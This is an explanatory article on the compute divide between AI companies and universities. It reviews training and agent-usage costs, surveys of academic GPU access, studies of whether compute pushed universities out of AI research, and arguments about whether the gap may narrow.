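# The compute divide between industry and academia in AI research

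## What is the compute divide between companies and universities?

The compute divide is the gap in access to computing power between the companies that build the leading AI systems and the university researchers who work on the same technology. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed coined the phrase in 2020. People who use it usually also mean that the most advanced AI research now costs too much for universities to take part in, and often that governments should pay to bring them back.

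"Compute" means the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. Most of this arithmetic happens on GPUs, chips that do thousands of operations at once.

Developers first pre-train a large language model by training it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This stage usually takes the most compute. It produces a foundation model, which developers can adapt to many tasks, often through reinforcement learning, a further round of training that rewards good answers. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Some developers publish a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough hardware can run, study and modify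 it. Universities can use these open-weight models without doing the pre-training themselves.

### How compute became something to buy

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. They had trained it in about six days on two gaming GPUs that a student could have bought. The result started the rush into deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

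Evidence that larger training runs give better models, and by a predictable amount, changed the economics. By 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had measured how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as training compute rises. They found a smooth curve in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by roughly a tenth. That improvement is small for so much compute, but because the curve was smooth, a company could fit it on small, cheap runs and forecast the result of a run hundreds of times larger before paying for it. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, still recommends loss as an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

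Companies can raise money for computing on the strength of a forecast, which university departments mostly can't do, and the sums involved have kept growing. The training compute of notable AI models has been doubling about every five months, or growing more than fivefold a year, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). If that rate held for the five years a university might expect to keep a machine, frontier training runs would be about 4,000 times larger at the end of the machine's life than at the start. Such a steep trend can't be extended that far with much confidence, but even a year or two of it is enough to leave a university's machine far behind the frontier.

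### Three claims under one name

Arguments about the compute divide tend to run together three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Companies have far more compute than universities.
2. The difference has displaced academics from some or all AI research.
3. The displacement harms the public, and governments should spend money on compute to reverse it.

In 2024, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI identified none that came from academia, as Allen and Taufer report. This often-cited statistic shows who builds large models, but not whether compute is the reason or whether academics ought to be building them. Academics could have left frontier research for other reasons, such as salaries, data or a lack of engineers, and their absence could do harm that more GPUs would not fix. Even if companies had a thousand times the compute of universities,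 academics could still do excellent work on questions that need little of it.

The argument that concentrated compute harms the public rests on its effect on the research agenda. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality*, a 2026 position paper for a machine-learning conference, argues that this concentration shapes which questions researchers ask, which results others can reproduce and who sets priorities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and others have used the rising cost of training runs to argue for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme of shared compute, data, models and training for researchers and educators.

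Access to compute also differs among universities, which is a separate problem from the gap with industry, though people often treat them as the same. Allen and Taufer find that researchers at R1 universities, the US category for the most research-intensive institutions, made up about 71% of the users of national shared computing systems between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Some of that is expected, since R1 universities employ many researchers. Research spending is similarly uneven. In a survey of US computing departments that grant doctorates, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. These figures cover all research spending, not just compute, but a department with $45 million can buy GPUs that one with a small fraction of that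 has to request.

The distinction between the gap separating companies from universities and the gap among universities matters for policy because a remedy for one can widen the other. A national programme that awards GPU time through competitive proposals may bring universities as a whole closer to companies but still favour those that already have staff to write the proposals.

### What academics have to work with

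The most detailed figures on academic access come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), an April 2024 survey that asked AI researchers at universities what hardware they could use for a single project. It received 50 responses from 35 institutions in several countries, and about 60% of the respondents were PhD students. The survey was shared by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels. The sample is small and self-selected, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Allen and Taufer still relied on the survey in November 2026.

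The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for a few days. Only 10% had access to Nvidia's H100, then the newest generation of data-centre GPU, and 85% had no budget for renting compute from cloud companies. Renting also costs more for steady use. A machine with eight A100s, the previous generation, cost less than $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Some respondents waited two or three days for their turn on a shared cluster, and 41% said their cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which limits the size of the models they can train.

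Access to compute varied enormously within academia. One professor at an American liberal arts college had only four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer and no cluster. A Swiss respondent was looking forward to a national initiative with 10,000 H100s for the country's universities.

Only 17% of respondents did any pre-training, all of it on models with under a billion parameters. Most used their GPUs to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones. Khandelwal and colleagues thought that many were ruling out pre-training too soon, and tested what such hardware could do with careful tuning. Their main example was Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Four A100s would need 41 days to repeat the job with default settings, or 18 with the best combination of software optimisations. A machine with four H100s costs about $130,000 and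 would take 8 days, while two gaming GPUs cost $4,000 and would take 108.

So academics can pre-train models, and larger ones than most of them try. How far is that from the frontier?

### The gap in training

Suppose a lab has four H100s to itself all year, which is a good deal more than the typical respondent had. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second for this kind of work, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second from each. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. The lab's annual total is then

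4 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy these four chips for about 200 years. A run of 10^26 would take about 2,000.

Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few steps of training, extrapolated to whole runs, and estimated that Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 69 days to train on four H100s. A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 90 days at the speed assumed here. The assumed speed is therefore a little low, and the estimate of 200 years should perhaps be 150. But the estimate still greatly understates the lab's difficulty, because a frontier model would not fit in the memory of four GPUs, so the lab could not train it in any amount of time.

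Until December 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much compute a frontier training run used, because companies keep these numbers from their competitors. Anthropic then disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the announcement as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", along with a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning.

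Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, pointed out that the word "most" in that statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26 FLOPs. The statement also may not describe other companies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he does not have their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

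For the lab with four H100s, the disclosure cuts the estimated training time from about 2,000 years towards a few hundred. This matters to anyone who regulates AI by counting FLOP but makes almost no difference to a professor. The gap is also large in dollars. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, also fell short of 10^26 FLOP and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Mollick added this to an article, and Simon Willison (2025) quoted it on his blog. At the prices in the 2024 survey, $30 million would buy about 230 machines with four H100s each.

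Better algorithms help universities because, every year, anyone who knows the methods needs less compute to reach a given level of ability. But companies keep many of their methods secret, and they apply the efficiency gains to a much larger stock of chips. McCandlish, who wants regulators to look beyond the size of single training runs, still calls compute an important foundation of AI research and development, according to IT之家.

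### The gap in running models

Running a finished model used to be the cheap part of AI research. A single question costs about a cent, so a researcher with a modest grant could ask many. Costs are higher with agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves, writing code, launching experiments and reading the results. A researcher may have several running at once.

At the start of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). About ten weeks after that report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave a median of $2,400 a day. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users ran up as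 much as $23,000. The speed of the median's fourfold rise fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

The median OpenAI researcher's AI use, at $2,400 a day, would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts a postdoctoral researcher's pay at around $50,000, so this would equal the pay of about twelve postdocs. The annual figure is extrapolated from the daily rate, and usage was far lower for most of 2026. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

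The dollar figures use list prices, which are what an outside customer would pay for the same number of tokens. These overstate OpenAI's own cost because they also cover a profit margin and a share of the cost of developing the model. When OpenAI's staff use its models, the company bears only the cost of running them, and even less if the chips would otherwise be idle. That is seldom the case, because Epoch AI describes the frontier labs as short of compute themselves, and a GPU running an OpenAI researcher's agents can't serve a paying customer or run another experiment. The true cost to the company is probably between the cost of the electricity and the list price.

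Academics without a discount or donated credits pay full list price. They can buy agent work by the day or even the hour, whereas a lab that cannot afford a whole training run gets nothing. But a $10,000 grant lasts about four days at the rate OpenAI's median researcher uses agents.

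## Has the need for compute pushed universities out of AI research?

Ahmed and Wahed (2020) conducted the first large study of whether the compute divide had pushed universities out of AI research, *The De-democratization of AI*. They gathered 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019, and concluded that companies and elite universities had gained ground in AI since 2012, that lower-ranked universities had lost it, and that compute was a large part of the reason. The findings about who gained and lost ground hold up fairly well, provided that "lost" is defined carefully, but the evidence that compute caused these changes is much weaker.

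### Papers at the top conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences. Ten of the 57 conferences in Ahmed and Wahed's study cover AI, including NeurIPS and ICML for machine learning and CVPR for computer vision. The other 47 cover fields such as algorithms, mobile computing and software engineering. Ahmed and Wahed assume that the Toronto group's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest transformed the ten AI conferences and left the other 47 much as they were. They can use 2012 as a natural experiment because hardly anyone expected the result, so universities and companies could not have rearranged their research in advance.

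To measure the effect, Ahmed and Wahed needed to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had never taken off. The simplest method compares growth at AI conferences with growth elsewhere, but it works only if the two were on parallel paths before 2012, and they could not confirm this. They turned to a more flexible method, generalised synthetic control. It extracts from the 47 non-AI conferences a few hidden trends that run through computer science as a whole, then uses each AI conference's record before 2012 to estimate how strongly that conference follows each trend. From 2012 on, it projects what would have happened had the conference kept following them in the same way. In outline, the number of papers from a given group at a given conference in a given year is

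papers = conference effect + year effect + β × (conference size) + (hidden trends × this conference's sensitivity to them) + effect of deep learning + noise.

For AI conferences from 2012 onward, the effect of deep learning is the actual number of papers minus the projected number. The effect is zero for earlier AI conferences and for all non-AI conferences.

The table shows the average effect, measured in papers per AI conference per year. Estimates in italics are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The main estimates use the 2018 QS World University Rankings, and the other columns use different ways of crediting papers or ranking universities.

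| Group | Main estimate | Credit split among authors | US News ranking | 2011 QS ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 | – | – |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 | +19.0 | +36.9 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | *+4.2* | −6.1 | +6.4 | *−6.1* |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | *−0.1* | −6.2 | *−7.1* | *−5.1* |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 | −14.9 | −13.9 |
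| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 | *−4.2* | −6.4 |

The technology firms are the 46 in the Fortune Global 500, and the very largest accounted for most of the gain in papers. Without the ten biggest, the gain for companies of every kind falls from 47 papers to 20. Large companies outside technology showed no gain.

Companies also did most of this publishing with academics. They added about 41 papers a year per conference with universities and 8 on their own. About 26 of the joint papers involved a top-50 university, compared with 4 for universities ranked 301 to 500. In the main estimates, a joint paper by Google and Stanford counts once for companies and once for elite universities, so the two large gains in the table overlap. When Ahmed and Wahed split the credit for each paper among its authors, both gains fell by about half.

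They ran one placebo test that treated the software engineering conferences as if deep learning had affected them, and found no effect. A second placebo test moved the shock to 2009 and also found no effect between 2009 and 2012 (p = 0.34). The published results of both tests are for large technology firms, so they support the companies' gain more directly than the lower-ranked universities' loss. The estimate of that loss, −14.3, is also less precise, with a standard error of 5.1 and a plausible range of roughly −24 to −4.

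### Fewer papers than what?

The losses that Ahmed and Wahed describe as crowding out are measured against a projection that accounts for how large each conference had become. The estimates don't show that universities ranked 201 to 300 published less than they used to, although the term "crowding out" may suggest it.

In the model, each extra 100 papers at a conference go with about 12.6 more from universities ranked 201 to 300. If an AI conference grew by 500 papers, the projection would be 63 more from these universities. If only 49 more appeared, the estimate would be a loss of 14, even though the universities had published much more than before. The estimates describe who got the new places at fast-growing conferences.

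When authors split the credit for a paper, their portions add up to one. At a conference of a given size, more credit for companies and top universities therefore leaves less for everyone else.

Adjusting for conference size also causes a problem. AI conferences grew partly because deep learning worked, so the adjustment removes some of the effect that Ahmed and Wahed wanted to measure. Without it, though, many groups would probably seem to have gained simply because the conferences were bigger. Ahmed and Wahed had no clean way to avoid both problems with their data.

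The proportional size of the losses is also hard to estimate. Ahmed and Wahed get 25% for universities ranked 301 to 500 by dividing their loss of 5.6 papers by their average of 22 papers per conference. But that average covers all 57 conferences, back to 2000. By the late 2010s the main AI conferences were much larger than the typical conference in the sample, so the true fraction is probably smaller. In Ahmed and Wahed's chart of deep-learning papers, the companies' share rises steadily while most other groups' shares stay fairly flat.

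A shrinking share of conference papers can hurt a university department even if it publishes more each year. Conference papers count heavily towards tenure in computer science, and a department that gets few of the new conference places falls behind its rivals.

### Was compute the cause?

The shock in this natural experiment is the success of deep learning, which raised the value of compute, data and talent at the same time. Companies had more GPUs and enormous private datasets, and could pay deep-learning researchers far more than universities could. Ahmed and Wahed predict that lower-ranked universities will fall behind because they lack all three, and cite a count of 180 professors whom large companies hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Their data would not distinguish a department that lost its only deep-learning professor from one without GPUs.

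Ahmed and Wahed try to isolate the effect of compute with a separate regression, using OpenAI's estimates of the compute behind the best-known AI models. After 2012, as compute rises, companies publish more papers and lower-ranked universities publish fewer. But the compute series has only one value per year, the same for every conference and university, so anything else that grew quickly over those years, such as AI salaries, could produce a similar result. Compute also grew so steeply that the 2019 value makes up about 85% of the sum of all 20 yearly values. Ahmed and Wahed mention taking logarithms, which would reduce 2019's weight, but the effects they report match the raw numbers, so the regression comes close to comparing 2019 with every other year.

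The timing of the companies' gain is a little more persuasive. The gain was small until 2014, while few researchers trained on GPUs, and grew fastest after 2016, when much larger training runs became practical. By 2019 it reached about 180 papers per conference. A gradual build-up of research staff would also fit this timing.

Ahmed and Wahed also compared the words in abstracts from AAAI, a general AI conference, between 2012 and 2018. They used TF-IDF, a standard score that is high for words that are frequent in one document but rare across the whole set. Terms such as "deep learning" and "recurrent neural network" scored highest for large technology firms. "GPU" scored higher for those firms and for top-50 universities than for universities ranked 301 to 500. Abstracts from the lower-ranked group put more emphasis on older methods, such as support vector machines, and on computational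 cost. NeurIPS abstracts showed a similar pattern.

This could be because researchers at lower-ranked universities were short of GPUs, or because they had trained in the older methods and kept using them. The analysis leaves out universities ranked 201 to 300, which had the largest losses.

The robustness checks in the table show that the pattern doesn't depend on one ranking or one way of counting. The loss for universities ranked 201 to 300 is between 12 and 15 papers in every column, and Ahmed and Wahed report similar results from another estimator, matrix completion. Using rankings from 2011 also rules out the possibility that deep learning itself changed the universities' ranks. But none of these checks can separate the effect of compute from the effects of talent or data, because Ahmed and Wahed did not know how much compute each university had and so could not compare universities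 that had GPUs with similar ones that didn't.

### Who trains the large models

The displacement is much clearer in building large models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) selected models in the top quarter by training compute for their time from a dataset of about 650 notable models. Academic labs made around 65% of these in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry teams working alone made about 81%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry alone produced 16 and academia alone produced one.

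The largest academic-led model in the study that learned from raw data without human labels was ProtT5-XXL, which models proteins. Its team trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, but used less than 1% of the compute of the largest industry model.

A lab with four H100s would need centuries for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so lack of compute alone is enough to keep it from training such a model. Having the compute wouldn't necessarily be enough to train one, however. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large runs also need dedicated engineers, while PhD students mostly work alone or in small teams.

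Broader measures also shifted toward industry. Its share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across 20 common benchmarks, companies, alone or with universities, held the best result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 on. Companies also hired almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

The newest full-year figures are even more lopsided. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, academia produced one, the two collaborated on five, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42 of the models.

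How much these numbers mean depends on how "notable" is defined. The AI Index takes its list from Epoch AI, which now includes a model if it advances the state of the art, has more than 5,000 citations, has more than a million monthly users, is historically significant or was expensive to train. The cost threshold is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Because a model can qualify by being expensive, the list is weak evidence that cost keeps academics off it. Companies can also reach a million users much more easily than universities can.

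Besiroglu and colleagues recognized the problem with selecting models by use and excluded those that qualified only because they were widely used or used in a prominent setting. But their main figure still covers only the top quarter of models by compute, so a lab with little compute can hardly appear in it, however good its work.

The data may hide some academic work in two other ways. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, a model counts as a collaboration only if academia and industry each supply at least 30% of its authors, so a company team of twenty that included two professors would still count as industry. Academic papers can also take years to become highly cited, a caution that BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's slide deck, repeats from the previous year's AI Index.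 Epoch AI may yet add some academic models from 2025, but it would have to add dozens to change the overall pattern.

The more serious limitation is that the list includes only trained models. It leaves out proofs, new benchmarks and experiments on other people's models, and academics do a great deal of that kind of work.

### What academics work on

If the need for compute pushed academics out of some topics and not others, their share of papers should have fallen most where compute became most important. Besiroglu and colleagues tested this on about 1.2 million papers in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. They measured how the use of words such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "billion" in abstracts changed between 2012 and 2021, and compared this with the change in the share of papers from purely academic teams. A 10% rise in compute words was associated with a fall of about 1.7%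 in the academic-only share, though the line in their chart implies 1.2%. The corresponding fall was larger in language research, at 2.4% for natural language processing and 2.8% for language modelling.

This correlation has at least two other possible explanations. A subfield may become commercially valuable, as machine translation did, which would bring in both companies and large budgets even if academics had all the GPUs they needed. The measure is also partly circular. Compute words grew by 33% in industry abstracts and 18% in academic ones, so when companies enter a subfield for any reason, its abstracts will tend to mention compute more. Besiroglu and colleagues checked that the pattern survives reasonable changes to the list of words, but changing the list doesn't solve either problem.

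A fall in the academic-only share can also mean that academics are writing with companies instead of leaving the topic. Other academics stayed by changing what they worked on. After Google released the open-weight language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it or its variants rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Those counts include industry papers, so they don't measure academic behaviour alone, but they show how quickly research can form around a model that others have paid for.

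Universities still publish by far the most AI papers. Among the 2024 AI publications whose authors' affiliations Stanford HAI could identify, 68% came from academia and 11% from industry. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and 6 of the 100 most-cited of 2024. Companies have become more secretive and now keep some of the work that used to appear in highly cited papers to themselves, so this drop should not be read as an academic comeback. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code.

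Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) examined whether ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had squeezed academics further, using about 127,000 papers posted between 2021 and 2025 in the AI section of arXiv, where researchers share work before formal publication. They used a language model to sort the authors' institutions. It could not place about a third of the papers, so they checked 50 of these by hand for each year and adjusted the totals accordingly. On the adjusted figures, purely academic papers were 64% of the total in both 2021 and 2025. Company-only papers stayed at 9%, and joint papers went from 27% to 28%. The number of papers more than tripled over the same period.

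These counts include everything researchers posted, and a minor paper about prompts counts as much as one introducing a new training method. They are good evidence against a general retreat of universities from AI research but provide little evidence about research at the frontier.

Maganur and Kejriwal do see a divide in how rarely academics and company researchers work together. They compare the number of joint papers with the number expected if authors were assigned to teams at random. For example, if four in five authors were academics and the rest worked for companies, a random team of five would include both 67% of the time. The actual rate was mostly between 23% and 37% of the random rate, or 33% to 47% after the adjustment for unidentified papers. They suggest the compute divide as a likely cause.

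That is a guess, and not an especially strong one. People tend to write papers with colleagues at their own institution, so almost any two kinds of institution would produce far fewer joint papers than random mixing would. The measure also showed no sustained trend over five years in which frontier training became far more expensive. And a shortage of compute could just as well lead academics to work with companies, which is how Ahmed and Wahed explained an increase in joint papers.

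## Is compute what holds academic researchers back?

In mid-2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked people who build and study AI in the United States what limited their work. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. About two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry. Most of them were more concerned about other limits than about compute.

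Each respondent picked the project that they thought had contributed most to their field in the past five years. Of these respondents, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the project's success. Only 52% said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. If the budget of their current project doubled, about half would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute. The budget question is more useful for judging what holds researchers back, because a resource can be vital to a project without being scarce.

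Respondents also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one because of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar GPU-hours (the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours each ran) for their most compute-intensive projects. According to CSET's summary of the results, most academics did not see compute as a major reason to leave for industry.

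Some of the survey answers suggest that compute does hold researchers back. Over the previous two years, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. Heavy users of compute, especially those in academia, worried most about getting enough of it in future. Gelles and colleagues conclude that the shortage is real for a small minority, mainly people working on large models.

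### Who answered, and when

Gelles and colleagues collected 31,066 email addresses, most of them from papers in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. They don't give a response rate, but if they wrote to everyone on the list, 533 responses would be a rate of about 1.7%. According to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, a repository of the survey's materials, adding 47 more responses gathered through personal networks left the core results unchanged. That is mildly reassuring, but we still know little about the roughly 30,000 people who may have ignored the email. The list also leaves out anyone who never published in a leading venue because they couldn't get GPUs.

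The similarity in GPU-hours is weaker evidence than it looks, because an hour on a gaming card counts the same as an hour on an H100. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that training Pythia-1B takes 768 GPU-hours on H100s but 5,184 on gaming GPUs, so a lab using gaming GPUs would appear to use nearly seven times as much compute for the same job. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have slower chips, but prefer GPU-hours to dollars because more respondents could report them, and because academics often use university machines that cost their project nothing. Their industry group also included people at start-ups and other small companies, so it doesn't represent the few laboratories that train frontier models.

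The survey took place about five months before ChatGPT was released. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that foundation-model papers rose from 2% of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Part of the rise came from a new conference devoted to language models, but the share at NeurIPS also rose, from 0.4% to 15.7%. The minority of researchers whose work depends on large models is probably much bigger now than when CSET ran its survey.

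A more basic problem is that researchers choose projects to fit the compute they have. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita themselves attribute the low level of concern to academics with little compute having settled into subfields that need little. One respondent deliberately avoided projects that a lack of compute would block, and added that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas". Someone who gave up on training large models years ago no longer abandons projects for lack of GPUs and can truthfully say that compute isn't a problem.

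The answers to the budget question also can't show what academics would have worked on if compute had been plentiful. Doubling a $100,000 grant would still not pay for a frontier training run, so even a professor who wants 10,000 GPUs might sensibly spend the money on a student. The answers are good evidence, though, that in 2022 most academics would have gained more from another colleague than from a modest amount of extra compute.

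### What it takes to publish

Hao and colleagues studied the hardware used in research on foundation models. They found 5,889 papers on these models among 34,828 accepted between 2022 and 2024, then added rejected and withdrawn submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for a total of 6,517. The senior author was an academic on 4,851 of these and worked in industry on 1,425. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, the same number that the typical academic had in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues.

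Academics write most of the papers about foundation models, and many of them have the hardware a typical paper needs. But only about 13% of the papers were mainly about pre-training, while 36% adapted or analysed models after pre-training and 49% dealt with running finished models. This split could mean either that academics have plenty to do without much compute, or that they have given up on pre-training because they can't afford it.

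Hao and colleagues also found that work from institutions with more computing throughput, measured in operations per second, tended to receive more citations. The number of GPUs alone correlated only modestly with citations, perhaps because it doesn't account for chip speed. Rejected ICLR papers used somewhat less compute on average than accepted ones, though the two distributions were very similar.

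These findings rest on incomplete data, since only 16.5% of the papers state how many GPUs they used. Hao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to extract the numbers, and checked it on 312 papers whose authors had filled in a survey. The authors gave GPU counts for 288 of these papers. Human readers could find counts in 172 papers, and GPT-4o mini found them in 116. Where there was both a published and a self-reported count, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than their paper indicated, often for experiments they left out. The median of four GPUs therefore probably understates what a whole project takes.

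Even with perfect data, the link between GPUs and citations would be hard to interpret. Famous universities have more GPUs, but they also have better-known professors, more students and wider networks, all of which attract citations. Successful groups can also win the grants that pay for hardware. Hao and colleagues recognise the first problem, but their comparison doesn't show how many extra citations a lab would get from an extra GPU.

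### Could the gap matter less over time?

A university that can't train a frontier model today might still catch up if extra compute buys less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make this case with a simple model. A small lab spends $1,000 on a training run every year. A frontier developer starts at the same $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from hardware that gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from algorithms that make each FLOP go 2.8 times as far. A model's loss then depends on its effective compute C, which counts both kinds of improvement:

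loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7. The developer soon has little left to remove, while the lab keeps improving. With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, when the developer is spending about $340 million on a run and the lab is still spending $1,000. With the shallower curve that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, the gap peaks after about ten years.

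The most doubtful assumption is that better algorithms help small runs as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), members of the same MIT group, tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without innovations from the past decade. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but at small scales they could account for less than 100-fold. Much of the progress came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the advantage of transformers grows with the size of the run. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for big runs are extrapolated far beyond what they tested.

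*Meek Models* implies a gain from algorithms of roughly 30,000-fold over ten years. If the small lab got only a 100-fold gain while the developer got the full amount, the gap in loss after ten years would be about 0.23 instead of 0.09. The gap would still close eventually, but too late to help someone planning a PhD. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that developers found algorithms that favour large runs because they were scaling up. If so, researchers who set out to improve small runs might find larger gains than the historical record suggests, and universities would have good reason to try.

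A second objection is that a small gap in loss can hide a large gap in ability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that the gap always closes in the long run on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, but can persist or grow on measures without one, such as the length of task a model can finish. If one model gets each step of a task wrong 1% of the time and another 0.5%, they score 99% and 99.5% on a test of single steps. But the first has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, while the second has an even chance of completing 138.

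Researchers who want to know how the newest models behave also can't wait several years for an equally good one to become affordable. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their argument covers models trained with reinforcement learning or on their own synthetic data, since such models can go beyond imitating human text.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best model costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use had moved much closer to the best model at any price. For models small enough to train cheaply, the data were inconclusive, and the gap may have stayed constant or grown. Researchers with small budgets seem to be catching up faster in the models they can pay to use than in the models they can train.

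### How much compute does a new idea need?

Academics could also influence frontier models without training any, by inventing methods that companies adopt. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

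Some of the most important advances in AI took little compute. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which the lab with four H100s described earlier could do in about seven hours. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a central step in transformers, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or four and a half days. The transformer came from Google and FlashAttention largely from Stanford. The lack of a huge cluster did not keep other researchers from making either advance, which fits the emphasis on talent in the CSET survey.

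The real requirements may have been higher. Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps at scale. Barnett's list also excludes methods that companies keep secret. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues add that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a lab with little compute could invent it and then discard it.

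Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median would be 10^24 FLOP, which would take the lab with four H100s about 20 years. Some ideas will still need few FLOP to test, and a quarter of those on Barnett's list needed almost none. But some of these needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across GPUs, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

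### Working with models that others trained

Most academics who use foundation models start from one that somebody else trained. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined about half a million papers that cite foundation models and found that 78% of the models researchers have adopted since 2019, across all the sciences, are open-weight. Researchers modified the model in 40% of cases when they adopted an open one, compared with 18% when they adopted a closed one.

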